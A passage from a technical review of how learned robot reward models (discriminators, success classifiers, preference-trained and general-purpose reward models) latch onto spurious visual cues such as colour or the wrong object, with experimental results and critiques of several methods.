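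Early stopping alone was not enough. The ordinary discriminator in the table below also used it, so the last two columns differ only in the constraining sets.

| Task | Data augmentation | Ordinary discriminator | With constraining sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | yes | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lifting | no | about 115 | about 165 |
| Lifting with two extra blocks | yes | about 30 | about 180 |
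| Lifting with two extra blocks | no | about 5 | about 10 |

Data augmentation with random cropping, rotation, noise and colour changes raised the ordinary discriminator's result with the extra blocks only from 5 to 30. It could not do much more, because the discriminator needs the red block's position to reward lifting it, and any distortion strong enough to hide the other blocks' positions would hide the red one's too. The constraining sets also needed augmentation and reached only about 10 without it, which the method's name and the headline comparison of 30 with 180 make easy to miss. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, helped slightly but also failed with the extra blocks.

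TRAIL reached the expert's level on four tasks that had no deliberately added cue: lifting, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and insertion. Early stopping alone did worse on all four and failed completely at insertion. An agent trained on the simulator's true reward solved only lifting. This was probably because it got no feedback until it had finished a task, whereas a discriminator scores every frame.

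The paper concludes that the method requires no knowledge of the possible spurious cues, and the designer indeed does not have to name the gripper or the blocks. However, the designer does have to know which images contain no task behaviour, and the cue must be visible in them. If a person's hand reached into the picture at the end of every demonstration, the first frames would not show it and the discriminator could keep using it. If too many frames were taken, the later ones would show real progress, which the discriminator would then learn to ignore. Performance was steady with 1 to 20 frames and fell gradually with more.

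The designer can instead run a random policy on both the expert's robot and the agent's, which gives longer recordings without purposeful behaviour. This worked about as well as using early frames in a test that combined the changed gripper with the extra blocks. Running the random policy requires access to the expert's original set-up, which may no longer exist.

### Penalising cues that vary between settings

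Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, don't ask the designer for irrelevant images. They rely on variety in the data, on the principle that a genuine sign of expert behaviour should be equally reliable in every setting, whereas a spurious one may not be. Let $f$ be the discriminator's raw output, before conversion to a probability, and $\mathcal{L}^e$ its classification error on data from setting $e$. The discriminator minimises

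$$\mathcal{L}^e(f) + \lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_w\,\mathcal{L}^e(w f)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2$$

The second term measures how much scaling every output by a number $w$ close to 1 would change the error in that setting. If one demonstrator always used a light gripper and another used it half the time, a discriminator that relied on colour should be more confident on the first demonstrator's data and less on the second's. No single scaling of its outputs can do both, so the penalty stays above zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

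This gives no protection against a cue that is identical in all the demonstrations, such as a light-coloured gripper. The settings can also come from the agent's own recordings at different stages of training, which Ovinnikov and Buhmann count as a source of variety. That could even be counterproductive if the gripper colour is constant, because the colour would separate expert from agent equally well at every stage, while skill would separate them less and less. The penalty might then favour the colour.

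The evidence for the method is mixed. Ovinnikov and Buhmann tested it on a two-dimensional navigation task with 10 demonstrations that took different detours. They report a consistent benefit, but the penalty improved the result in only 16 of the 32 combinations of method, penalty strength and number of discriminator updates. The penalty did better with simulated walking robots, where it raised the return in all 16 comparisons. In one comparison, a four-legged robot's return rose from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, though results varied widely between runs. The method also beat a standard smoothness penalty in 15 of the 16 comparisons, which suggests that the gains did not come merely from restraining the discriminator. But nobody had planted or identified a spurious cue in the walking tasks, and the inputs were numbers such as positions rather than images, which Ovinnikov and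 Buhmann left to future work.

### Asking a person about the highest-scored images

A success classifier needs only examples of the finished task, not full demonstrations, but a policy can find images that the classifier wrongly accepts. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, using a real Sawyer arm that worked from 84-by-84-pixel camera images alone. For each of three tasks, a person supplied 80 images of success, such as a mug standing on a coaster. The reward was the logarithm of the classifier's success probability.

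At fixed intervals during training, the system showed the person the image with the highest success probability since the last query and asked whether the task was complete. It then added the answer to the training data and updated the classifier. Singh and colleagues found that this worked better than asking about the image on which the classifier was least certain, as active learning systems often do. The errors that mislead a policy are false positives, which occur only among images that the classifier scores highly. A run needed 25 to 75 answers over thousands of robot steps.

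They combined the queries with VICE, an earlier method that works like a discriminator, treating every image the agent produces as a failure and only the supplied examples as successes. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Queries | Fixed classifier | Queries alone | VICE alone | VICE with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
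| Draping a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The fixed classifier failed on every task. This fits the argument that policies exploit its errors, although the experiment did not establish which visual features caused those errors. In VICE, a "yes" from the person also moves one of the agent's own images into the set of successes. This weakens any cue, such as a change in lighting, that separates the person's original examples from everything the agent records. That may partly explain why queries helped VICE so much with the mug, but Singh and colleagues did not test it.

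Human queries can correct a reward model's reliance on a cue that nobody suspected, but only if the policy reaches a high-scoring failure and the person recognises it as one. They don't help when the failure also looks like success to the person from the camera's angle, as happened in OpenAI's grasping task. Constraining sets need no further labels once training has begun, but they only address cues that appear in the chosen frames.

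### Discriminators and success classifiers since 2024

The 2019 results came from small networks, mostly in simulation, but both kinds of reward are still used. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) trains a discriminator on the internal states of a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. *World Action Verifier* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for simulated manipulation tasks, with images from two cameras.

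Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, used imitation rewards on real robots. Their discriminator compares compressed representations of the camera images and other observations. The network that produces these representations is trained only to predict the results of the robot's own actions, so training the discriminator can't change it to emphasise incidental differences between the robot and the expert. The robot learned to pick up and place an object in under 40 minutes, with a success rate of 82% at the best checkpoint and 68% at the end of training. The success rate also fell from 100% to 62% in a block-pushing task and from 55% to 35% in placing a mug on a plate.

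One would expect falls like these if the discriminator began relying on irrelevant features as the robot improved. Han and colleagues attribute them to the general instability of adversarial training, and their comparisons don't separate the two explanations. Scoring held-out demonstrations, as Żołna and colleagues did, would help tell them apart. Choosing the best checkpoint also required success labels, which someone using the method without any reward would not have.

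*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* changed the discriminator's training, whereas *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) changes its input. The method compares consecutive video frames and records only whether each pixel's brightness rose, fell or stayed about the same. This removes constant colours and most differences in lighting. The reward is still $-\log(1-D)$, computed from features of this simplified video. In the hardest of the simulated movement tasks, where the expert's videos looked different from the agent's surroundings, the method earned an average return of 898, against 203 for the strongest earlier method, which relied on data augmentation. With only the background changed, it earned 858 against 441. The earlier method did better in one test with a simulated hand opening a door under different lighting (150 against 111).

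This method should work well against a repainted gripper, but probably not against the two extra blocks. When the camera is still, motion alone would not show stationary objects, so Ramazzina and colleagues shift one frame by a pixel to keep their outlines. A discriminator could presumably still memorise where those outlines were. The method can also remove information that the task needs, as its developers acknowledge. For example, "Lift the red block" would be difficult if the red and blue blocks were equally bright.

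Leaving out images has a similar drawback. In its main experiments, *TAD* (2026) gives the discriminator joint positions from single frames, so wall colours and stray objects can't influence it, but joint positions don't show whether a cup is on a plate. Rewards based on numerical inputs can also fail for other reasons. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tested a discriminator for a table-top game by changing one input at a time. The discriminator had learned a relevant feature, how close the player's peg was to the ball, and ranked different distances perfectly. Its accuracy stayed at a healthy-looking 55 to 60%, yet the agent trained on it played badly. The differences in its output were small, and the study suggests that the size of the actions alone may have helped it tell expert from agent.

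The usual approach now is to build a separate success classifier for each task and restrict what it can see. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe HIL-SERL, a system that typically uses 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which take about five minutes to collect. They crop the camera images to the area that matters, and add examples if the classifier makes false positives or false negatives. The classifiers were generally more than 95% accurate, and the trained policies succeeded in 100% of trials on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a computer. *PAKT* (2026) also trains a success classifier for each task, and its policies succeeded in 98 to 100% of trials.

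These results are far better than the 0% of Singh and colleagues' fixed classifier, but the classifier is only one of several differences. HIL-SERL also gives the policy 20 to 30 demonstrations and lets a person take over the robot during training, which both keep the policy near behaviour that really succeeds. Collecting failures deliberately probably matters too. Someone building a classifier for one drawer can include attempts on the wrong drawer among the failures, whereas general-purpose reward models such as Robometer often reward such attempts, as Luo and colleagues showed in *CriticHack*.

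A narrow classifier on a real robot can still pick up the wrong feature. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the training demonstrations, horizontal pulls had mostly occurred in front of a white background, and the policy learned to associate the two. One method for finding the harmful demonstrations trained classifiers to separate successful from failed attempts. These classifiers appeared to rely on the stacked book, which was merely present when the policy failed, rather than the white background that caused the failure. Another method, which estimated each demonstration's effect on the policy's performance, identified the horizontal pulls against white. After the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations accordingly, the robot succeeded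 84% of the time.

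## Preference-trained rewards that learn colour instead of size

Christiano and colleagues trained their reward models on people's choices between short clips. Choosing the better of two clips is easier than giving a demonstration or a numerical score, but the choice does not record the person's reason, so any visible difference between the clips could explain it. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated scenes with a large and a small cube. The preferred clip always showed the robot handling the large cube, which had the same colour throughout training. After the researchers swapped the colours, the accuracy of models that learned from images fell from 83% to 17% on one task and from 100% to 5% on another.

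### From choices to a reward

Most methods of this kind use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Let $r(A)$ be the total reward of clip $A$, added up over its steps. The probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Two clips with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a clip whose reward is 2 higher than the other's has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$.

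The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a feature that adds the same amount to both rewards cancels out. If both clips show the same blue wall, the wall cannot explain the choice, but a feature that differs between the clips can. If the larger cube is always red, the choices fit a reward for size, a reward for colour or any mixture of the two.

The difficulty also arises outside robotics. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* lists causal misidentification among the persistent problems of training reward models for language models on preferences.

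### Irrelevant inputs, noisy choices and hidden state

Tien and colleagues studied what makes such errors worse. Their reward models took numbers as input instead of images, and a program generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they could change one factor at a time.

In the task where an arm had to reach a target, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the reward model also received irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and angular velocities. Removing all of these inputs drastically improved the trained policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. The arm learned to spin because angular velocity had a slight positive correlation with reward in the training clips, and spinning pushed the velocity far beyond anything in those clips. Increasing the training data from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised the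 success rate only from 4% to 10%.

One of the simulated labellers in the noise experiments chose between clips at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which produced the wrong label for only about 3% of pairs. The reward models still had high test accuracy, but policies trained on them did much worse. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, ignoring harmless changes such as rescaling. On the original data in the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the situations that the policies reached during training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130), so anyone comparing the two on the original data would have chosen the wrong model.

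Hiding state information from the reward model lowered success the most. In the feeding task, the trained policy succeeded in 97% of attempts when the reward model could observe where the food was. When the reward model could not, the policy succeeded in only 4%, because it brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A policy that also could not observe the food but was trained on the true reward succeeded in 99%, so the robot could feed the patient without this information, but the reward model needed it to judge the feeding.

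None of the three factors explains the failure on a third task, scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Policies failed even with perfect preferences, no irrelevant inputs and every relevant quantity available. Scratching requires contact at the right place, movement between contacts and limited force, all at once. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single input recording whether the robot had just scratched successfully. Tien and colleagues suspect that the model learned simple correlations that held throughout a clip instead of a rule combining several conditions. If so, images could make the problem worse, because the model must work out even the size of a cube from many pixels.

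Two possible remedies also failed. A penalty for moving away from the training data made performance worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the network that estimated the penalty. In a preliminary test of fresh comparisons, the researchers ran 50 rounds of adding ten clips from the latest policy, labelling them and updating both models. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. Fresh comparisons helped Christiano and colleagues' agent at Pong, but this result suggests they are not a reliable remedy.

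### Preference data collected in advance

In offline preference learning, the clips are fixed before training starts, so fresh comparisons aren't available. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces six small grid-world tasks for studying spurious cues in this setting. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. The water is still when an agent has walked straight to the goal and stopped, so a reward model can mistake still water for success. In another task, the agent has to pick up a key. Most keys are yellow during training and most other objects are not, but at test time every colour is equally likely. The reward model receives the type, position and colour of objects as a list of numbers, so this task tests colour as a cue but doesn't test vision.

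The standard method often learned the right goal in some training runs and the spurious one in others. Chen and colleagues' alternative, IMPEC, spends part of its budget of comparisons on choosing and ranking clips:

1. It estimates which clip's rank would most reduce the uncertainty about the reward model's weights.
2. It asks for comparisons with clips that are already ranked until it finds the new clip's place in the order.
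3. It infers the remaining comparisons. If the new clip beats the fourth-ranked clip, it must also beat every clip ranked below that.

IMPEC, using the same number of questions, raised the average return from 12.9 to 18.1 in an empty grid and from 8.7 to 17.7 in a grid with lava. The evidence is weak because each average covers five runs and the p-values for these two tasks were 0.10 and 0.08. On the task with the yellow keys, the return rose only from 10.6 to 11.5 (p = 0.26), so the method may not help with colour.

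More data did help the standard method on the task used for that test. With 1,500 comparisons, it became as consistent as IMPEC was with 300. This is possible when the data contain exceptions to the cue, such as clips where the water is still but the agent is not at the goal. Hwang and colleagues removed all such exceptions from their training data.

### Two cubes with their colours swapped

Hwang and colleagues created four tasks in the robot simulator ManiSkill: picking up, pushing, placing and pulling the larger of two cubes. One cube was red and the other blue. Each training pair had one clip of the robot handling the larger cube, which a program marked as preferred, and one of it handling the smaller cube. The larger cube was always red for Pick and Pull and always blue for Push and Place. The researchers swapped the colours for the test.

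Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues explain in *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, an earlier version of the work, that the two clips in an image pair followed the same motion plan. The clips differed in which cube the robot handled and where that cube started, but hardly at all in timing or smoothness. Size and colour were therefore almost the only systematic differences a model could learn from.

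The table shows the accuracy of a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on each task separately, averaged over three training runs. One version received 128-by-128-pixel camera images, and the other received the size, colour and position of each cube as numbers.

| Task | Larger cube in training | Images, training colours | Images, swapped | Numbers, training colours | Numbers, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
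| Pick | red | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.980 | 0.540 |
| Push | blue | 1.000 | 0.610 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Place | blue | 0.980 | 0.460 | 1.000 | 0.830 |
| Pull | red | 1.000 | 0.053 | 1.000 | 0.867 |

The drop was smaller with numerical inputs on every task, probably because they give the size directly, which makes it as easy to use as colour. In an image, a cube's apparent size also changes with its distance from the camera, while its colour stays the same. The comparison isn't clean, because the numerical models trained on 1,000 pairs of four-step clips recorded from trained policies, while the image models trained on 500 pairs of 64-step clips produced by a motion planner. Even so, the results suggest that experiments with numerical inputs, including those by Tien and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, may understate how easily a reward model learns colour from images.

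### What the swapped accuracy reveals

Suppose a model uses only colour and ranks the clip with the red cube higher in a share $a$ of the Pick pairs. With the training colours, the red cube is larger, so the model's accuracy is $a$. After the swap, the blue cube is larger, so the model is right only when it ranks the red clip lower, and its accuracy is $1-a$. A model that used only size would have the same accuracy before and after the swap.

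Most models will fall somewhere in between. Let $s$ be the share of pairs that a model gets right with either colouring and $w$ the share it gets wrong with either. If $b$ is the accuracy after the swap, then

$$a + b = 1 + s - w$$

because pairs in $s$ count twice, pairs in $w$ not at all, and every other pair once. This assumes that the two test sets differ only in colour.

On Pick, the two accuracies add up to exactly 1, as they would if the model used colour alone. This means that size gave the model no net advantage. It doesn't prove that the model used only colour, because the sum would also be 1 if other features helped on as many pairs as they hurt.

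On Pick, both cubes are visible in every clip, and the model also apparently failed to recognise which one the robot was handling in about a sixth of the pairs. Colour predicted the preferred clip perfectly in training, so a model that always identified the handled cube's colour would have scored 1.000 before the swap, not 0.833. The images contained the necessary information, because a model that also received reasons for the preferences reached 0.980 with the training colours.

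Push does not fit the colour rule, which predicts an accuracy of 0 after the swap, whereas the measured accuracy was 0.610. The model made no errors with the training colours, so $w$ is 0 and $s$ is 0.610. A cue that the swap left unchanged, most likely size, decided 61% of the pairs, and colour decided the other 39%. These figures are averages over three runs, so they could also come from one run that learned size completely and two that relied mostly on colour. By the same calculation, colour decided about 95% of the pairs on Pull.

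Swapping the colours is more informative here than assigning them at random. With random colours, the expected accuracy is the average of $a$ and $b$, which is 0.50 for Pick and about 0.53 for Pull, so the models would appear to have learned nothing. The swap shows that they had learned a rule, which gave the wrong answer most of the time once the colours were swapped.

### A blue or grey floor

Hwang and colleagues ran a second image experiment in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot tasks. The robot had to push a puck to a goal, either directly (Push) or around a wall (Push-Wall). A scripted expert produced all the clips, with a little random noise in its movements in the preferred clips and ten times as much in the rejected ones. Preferred clips had a blue floor and rejected clips a grey one in Push, and the colours were reversed in Push-Wall.

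After the researchers swapped the floor colours, the plain model's accuracy was 0.233 on Push and 0.113 on Push-Wall. They do not report its accuracy with the training colours, so the full calculation isn't possible. But the share of pairs the model gets right with both colourings can't exceed its accuracy after the swap, so it judged at most 23.3% of the Push pairs and 11.3% of the Push-Wall pairs correctly using evidence independent of the floor. The models relied on the floor even though the heavy noise made the rejected behaviour much worse, which gave them a relevant difference to learn from.

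A simple precaution against the floor cue is to compare only clips with the same floor, so that its contribution largely cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. That would not work for the cubes, because every scene contains both colours and the robot chooses between them. The cubes are also the more dangerous cue, because a policy can pick up the red one.

### Letting a stated reason explain the choice

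Hwang and colleagues' remedy, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model that stays fixed during training converts the task description and the reason into lists of numbers called embeddings, $\theta$ for the task and $\psi$ for the reason. A trainable network converts the clip into an embedding $\phi$ of the same length, and the reward is the dot product $r = \phi^\top\theta$.

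ReCouPLe splits the clip's embedding into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel$$

The reward splits in the same way, into $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel^\top\theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp^\top\theta$. Training then applies the Bradley-Terry loss to $r_\parallel$ alone, so only the part connected with the reason can explain the choice. In the stricter version of the method, the equality version, a second loss pushes the remaining parts of the two rewards to be the same:

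$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eq}} = \big(r_\perp(A) - r_\perp(B)\big)^2$$

The looser, inequality version only encourages the difference in $r_\parallel$ to be larger than the difference in $r_\perp$, and keeps the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the whole reward. This suits clips that differ in many relevant ways when the stated reason covers only one of them. Both versions penalise $r_\parallel$ for making up too large a share of the reward, to prevent the network from moving everything into the reason's direction.

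In a two-dimensional example with $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (0.8, 0.6)$, suppose the network gives the preferred clip the embedding $(1, 2)$ and the rejected clip $(1, 0)$. Their rewards are 2.0 and 0.8, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would assign the correct choice a probability of 77%. But the entire reward difference comes from the component perpendicular to the reason. In ReCouPLe, both clips have $r_\parallel = 0.8$, so the choice gets a probability of 50%, and the equality loss adds a penalty of $1.2^2 = 1.44$. Embeddings of $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ would fit the same choice with no equality penalty.

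These formulas do not connect the direction $\psi$ with the appearance of a large cube. The network that processes the clips could encode colour in that direction, and with a single task where the large cube is always red, colour would satisfy the losses as well as size does. Using several tasks that share the same reason but have opposite colours probably prevents this. A high value along $\psi$ has to go with red in Pick and blue in Push, and size fits both. The network could still learn a separate colour for each task, but that rule is more complicated.

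In both image experiments, the cue pointed in opposite directions in different tasks. Hwang and colleagues report no results for ReCouPLe trained on a single task, or on several tasks in which the preferred colour is always the same, so it is unclear whether the remedy generalises to those cases.

### How much accuracy the reasons recovered

The table gives the accuracy of image models after the swap. The extra-score method also uses the reasons, but without the split. It trains the model to score the preferred clip higher on both the task and the reason.

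| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, choices only | 0.167 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.053 |
| Four tasks, choices only | 0.533 | 0.867 | 0.833 | 0.587 |
| Four tasks, reasons as an extra score | 0.807 | 0.967 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| Four tasks, ReCouPLe (equality) | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| Four tasks, ReCouPLe (inequality) | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 |

ReCouPLe came close to perfect accuracy, but much of the recovery came from simpler changes. Training on four tasks together, without any reasons, raised accuracy on Pull from 0.053 to 0.587, and adding the extra score raised it to 0.833. Hwang and colleagues call the benefit of the extra score slight. That description fits the result on Pick when the models trained on only Pick and Push, where the extra score raised accuracy from 0.167 to 0.290, but it does not fit the four-task results.

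With only those two tasks, ReCouPLe's equality version scored 0.707 on Pick and 0.987 on Push. The lower result for Pick supports the view that the variety of tasks contributes to the method's performance. In the Meta-World experiment with the coloured floors, the inequality version did best, scoring 0.793 on Push and 0.900 on Push-Wall, compared with 0.367 and 0.227 for the plain model trained on both tasks. The inequality version is looser and is meant for data like these, where the reasons vary from pair to pair and the clips differ in more than one relevant way.

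The advantage was much smaller when the models received numbers. Over the four cube tasks, the equality version averaged 0.878 after the swap, compared with 0.864 for the plain model trained on the same tasks. The inequality version averaged 0.819, worse than using no reasons. The equality version's benefit was clearer with two tasks, Pick and Place, where it scored 0.820 and 0.940, compared with 0.600 and 0.820 for the plain model.

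Hwang and colleagues ran several further tests on this two-task version with numerical inputs. In one, only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason, and the rest used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The equality version still scored 0.783 on Pick and 0.940 on Place, so a person might not need to explain every choice. It is unknown whether this also holds for images. In another test, which used 16 paraphrases of the reasons per task, the scores rose to 0.867 and 0.967, although some paraphrases mentioned the cube's colour.

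More comparisons did not fix the plain model. Going from 200 to 2,000 pairs per task raised its accuracy on Pick from 0.573 to 0.693, while the equality version's rose from 0.733 to 0.913. Hwang and colleagues say that the methods they compared against quickly reached a ceiling. That fairly describes the plain model, but the extra-score method improved from 0.540 to 0.760 on Pick, a larger gain than the equality version's.

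### From better rewards to better policies

The researchers also trained policies in the colour-swapped scenes, using rewards learned from numbers. They scored a fixed set of recorded attempts of varying quality with each reward model, then trained a policy on only those attempts. The policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained on the plain or extra-score rewards, most noticeably on Pick and Pull. They also did better than policies that copied the recorded actions.

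Another test used Pick-Place, a Meta-World task that the reward models had not trained on. ReCouPLe's two versions predicted 66% and 63% of the preferences correctly, compared with 55% for both of the other methods. Hwang and colleagues report up to twice the policy performance on the new task. Across the Meta-World experiments, they found a correlation of 0.92 between a reward model's accuracy under changed conditions and the success of its policy.

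That seems to conflict with Tien and colleagues' reaching task, where a policy trained with an accurate reward model performed poorly. But they measured accuracy on clips similar to the training data, where a shortcut still works. Their policies could also search for new behaviour that the reward model overrated, which a policy trained on a fixed set of recordings has less opportunity to do. The correlation may rest on few data points, since the experiment compared only four reward-learning methods.

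The rewards learned from images relied most on colour, but there are no policy results for them. After the swap, the plain Pull model scored the clip with the smaller cube higher in about 95% of pairs, so a policy trained on its scores would probably learn to pull the wrong cube. With the training colours, the same reward would favour the right cube, and the policy's behaviour would not reveal the fault.

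### Synthetic preferences and a planted cue

All the experiments of Hwang and colleagues took place in simulation, and no person supplied a preference or a reason. In the cube tasks, every reason was correct and referred to the one feature that mattered. The Meta-World reasons were somewhat more realistic. The program divided the true reward into components, such as gripping the puck or bringing it closer to the goal, and calculated the preferred clip's advantage $\Delta_j$ on each. It then chose reason $j$ with probability

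$$\Pr(j) = \frac{e^{\Delta_j}}{\sum_k e^{\Delta_k}}$$

so that it usually named an important component but sometimes a minor one. Real people may also give vague or mistaken reasons, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

The researchers also designed the data so that colour always matched the preferred choice. The results show what a reward model can learn from such data, but not how often ordinary robot data contain a cue this reliable. If a fifth of the large cubes had been blue, the plain model would have had counterexamples to learn from and might have done much better.

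Stated reasons are easier to supply than constraining sets because the person only has to say what mattered in the clip. A constraining set requires them to suspect colour and know where to find images that show the cue but no progress on the task. But a person stating a reason has to be right about what happened. In OpenAI's grasping task, someone fooled by the camera angle would have preferred the clip "because it grasps the object", and that reason would have reinforced the mistake.

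## General-purpose robot rewards that credit the wrong object

Hwang and colleagues built the colour cue into their training data, so their results don't show how reward models behave without a planted cue. General-purpose reward models are a useful test because their developers train them on very large collections of recordings from many laboratories, and other people use them on new tasks without further training. Two of these models, Robometer and RoboReward, give high scores to some wrong-object failures, such as opening the upper drawer of a cabinet after an instruction to open the middle one. When researchers trained a simulated robot on either model's scores, it opened the correct drawer more often, but it also opened the wrong one more often.

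### How Robometer learns to score

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *ROBOMETER* on about 1.06 million video-instruction pairs. The videos show 21 kinds of robot, as well as people doing similar tasks. *Robometer* (2026), the extended version of the paper, lists the sources. About 80% of the pairs come from collections of expert demonstrations and only 13% from collections that mix successes with failures. Nearly three quarters of the recordings in the mixed collections were made in simulators.

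Robometer is built on a vision-language model with four billion parameters. It receives an instruction and eight frames from a video, and it learns from two main signals. One is progress, labelled by elapsed time in successful demonstrations. Failed attempts have no such label, because progress in them can rise and fall. The other signal is therefore a comparison, in which the model sees two videos and one instruction and predicts which video carries out the instruction better. The developers create these comparisons automatically in three ways:

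- They pair a successful attempt with a failed or less complete attempt at the same task.
- They pair a video that matches the instruction with a video of a different task, whose progress label is 0 at every frame.
- They pair a normal video with a copy in which a stretch runs backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested the effect of the comparisons on recordings from laboratories outside the training data. They measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A model trained on progress alone reached 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts to the comparisons raised it to 0.64. Robometer also learns to output the probability that the task is complete, and most of the experiments below use this probability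 as the reward.

Pairing videos of different tasks should teach Robometer to use the instruction. In tests on new recordings, it chose the video that matched the instruction in 97.6% of such pairs. However, different tasks usually involve different actions or scenes, so the model can often choose correctly without identifying the object. In half of the training pairs, both videos came from the same data set, to discourage the model from recognising the data set instead of the task. But even these pairs did not necessarily show the same action on different objects in the same scene.

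### False positives in a rival model

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues compared Robometer with RoboReward-4B, the smaller version of a model that grades attempts from 1 to 5. A real robot arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The initial policy succeeded in 20% of trials. It then trained for about 40 minutes with one of the two reward models, which supplied the reward and determined when an attempt had succeeded. The success rate over 20 trials rose to 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward.

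The extended paper reports that during training, Robometer marked 18 attempts as successful, all correctly, while RoboReward marked 51, of which 45 were false positives. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot was handling something other than the bowl. Each false positive rewarded the mistake and ended the attempt before the robot could correct it. The policy trained on RoboReward still became more successful, so a rising success rate did not mean the reward was accurate.

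In a similar example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), a robot was told to put an onion in a pot but left the onion on the table and put an egg on the pot. RoboReward-4B gave this attempt 4 out of 5, and the larger RoboReward-8B gave it 5. The example comes from the developers of a competing model, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors occur. *RoboReward* (2026) itself warns that giving failures too much reward can reinforce the wrong behaviour.

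Robometer's record of no false positives is also limited evidence, because it comes from one task involving a bowl, which is easy to tell apart from most other things on a table. The developers published an example of a wrong-object failure that Robometer scored low, but they did not systematically test Robometer on objects that look alike.

### Training a robot to open the middle drawer

Luo and colleagues ran such a test in *CriticHack*. Their main task was to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet by at least 54 mm while the upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot did not open the middle drawer far enough and pulled the upper one more than 20 mm further out. The researchers determined these outcomes from the simulator's drawer positions, which the reward models never received.

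The robot used a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short sequence of arm movements. The policy had learned from demonstrations, without a reward model. The researchers then trained it for 5,040 attempts on one reward at a time, keeping the reward models fixed. In a control condition, the reward was how far the middle drawer had actually opened.

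The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points, averaged over three to five runs.

| Reward used for training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
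| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The wrong-object increase was larger in each of the five Robometer runs (9.2 to 13.5 points) than in any of the five control runs (−0.4 to 4.1). Three more runs of each kind gave the same result. Both kinds of run used the same task, starting policy and training algorithm, so the difference must come from the reward.

The third row uses the recipe that worked well for the bowl. It penalizes the robot for every step, adds Robometer's progress score, and ends the attempt when Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the probability reached this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of true successes. Ending attempts automatically therefore does not protect against crediting the wrong object.

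The success rate also misses part of the problem, because the robot can succeed while opening both drawers. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of the increase came from attempts in which the robot also pulled the upper drawer further open, compared with about a quarter of the increase in the control runs.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different cabinet layout and starting policy. Robometer training raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, whereas training on true completion raised success by 13.3 and slightly lowered wrong-object failures. Both increases under Robometer came mainly from attempts that had previously achieved little. In five runs, 302 such attempts became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. The repeat is weaker evidence than the main experiment because its starting policy had already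 trained on scores from both reward models.

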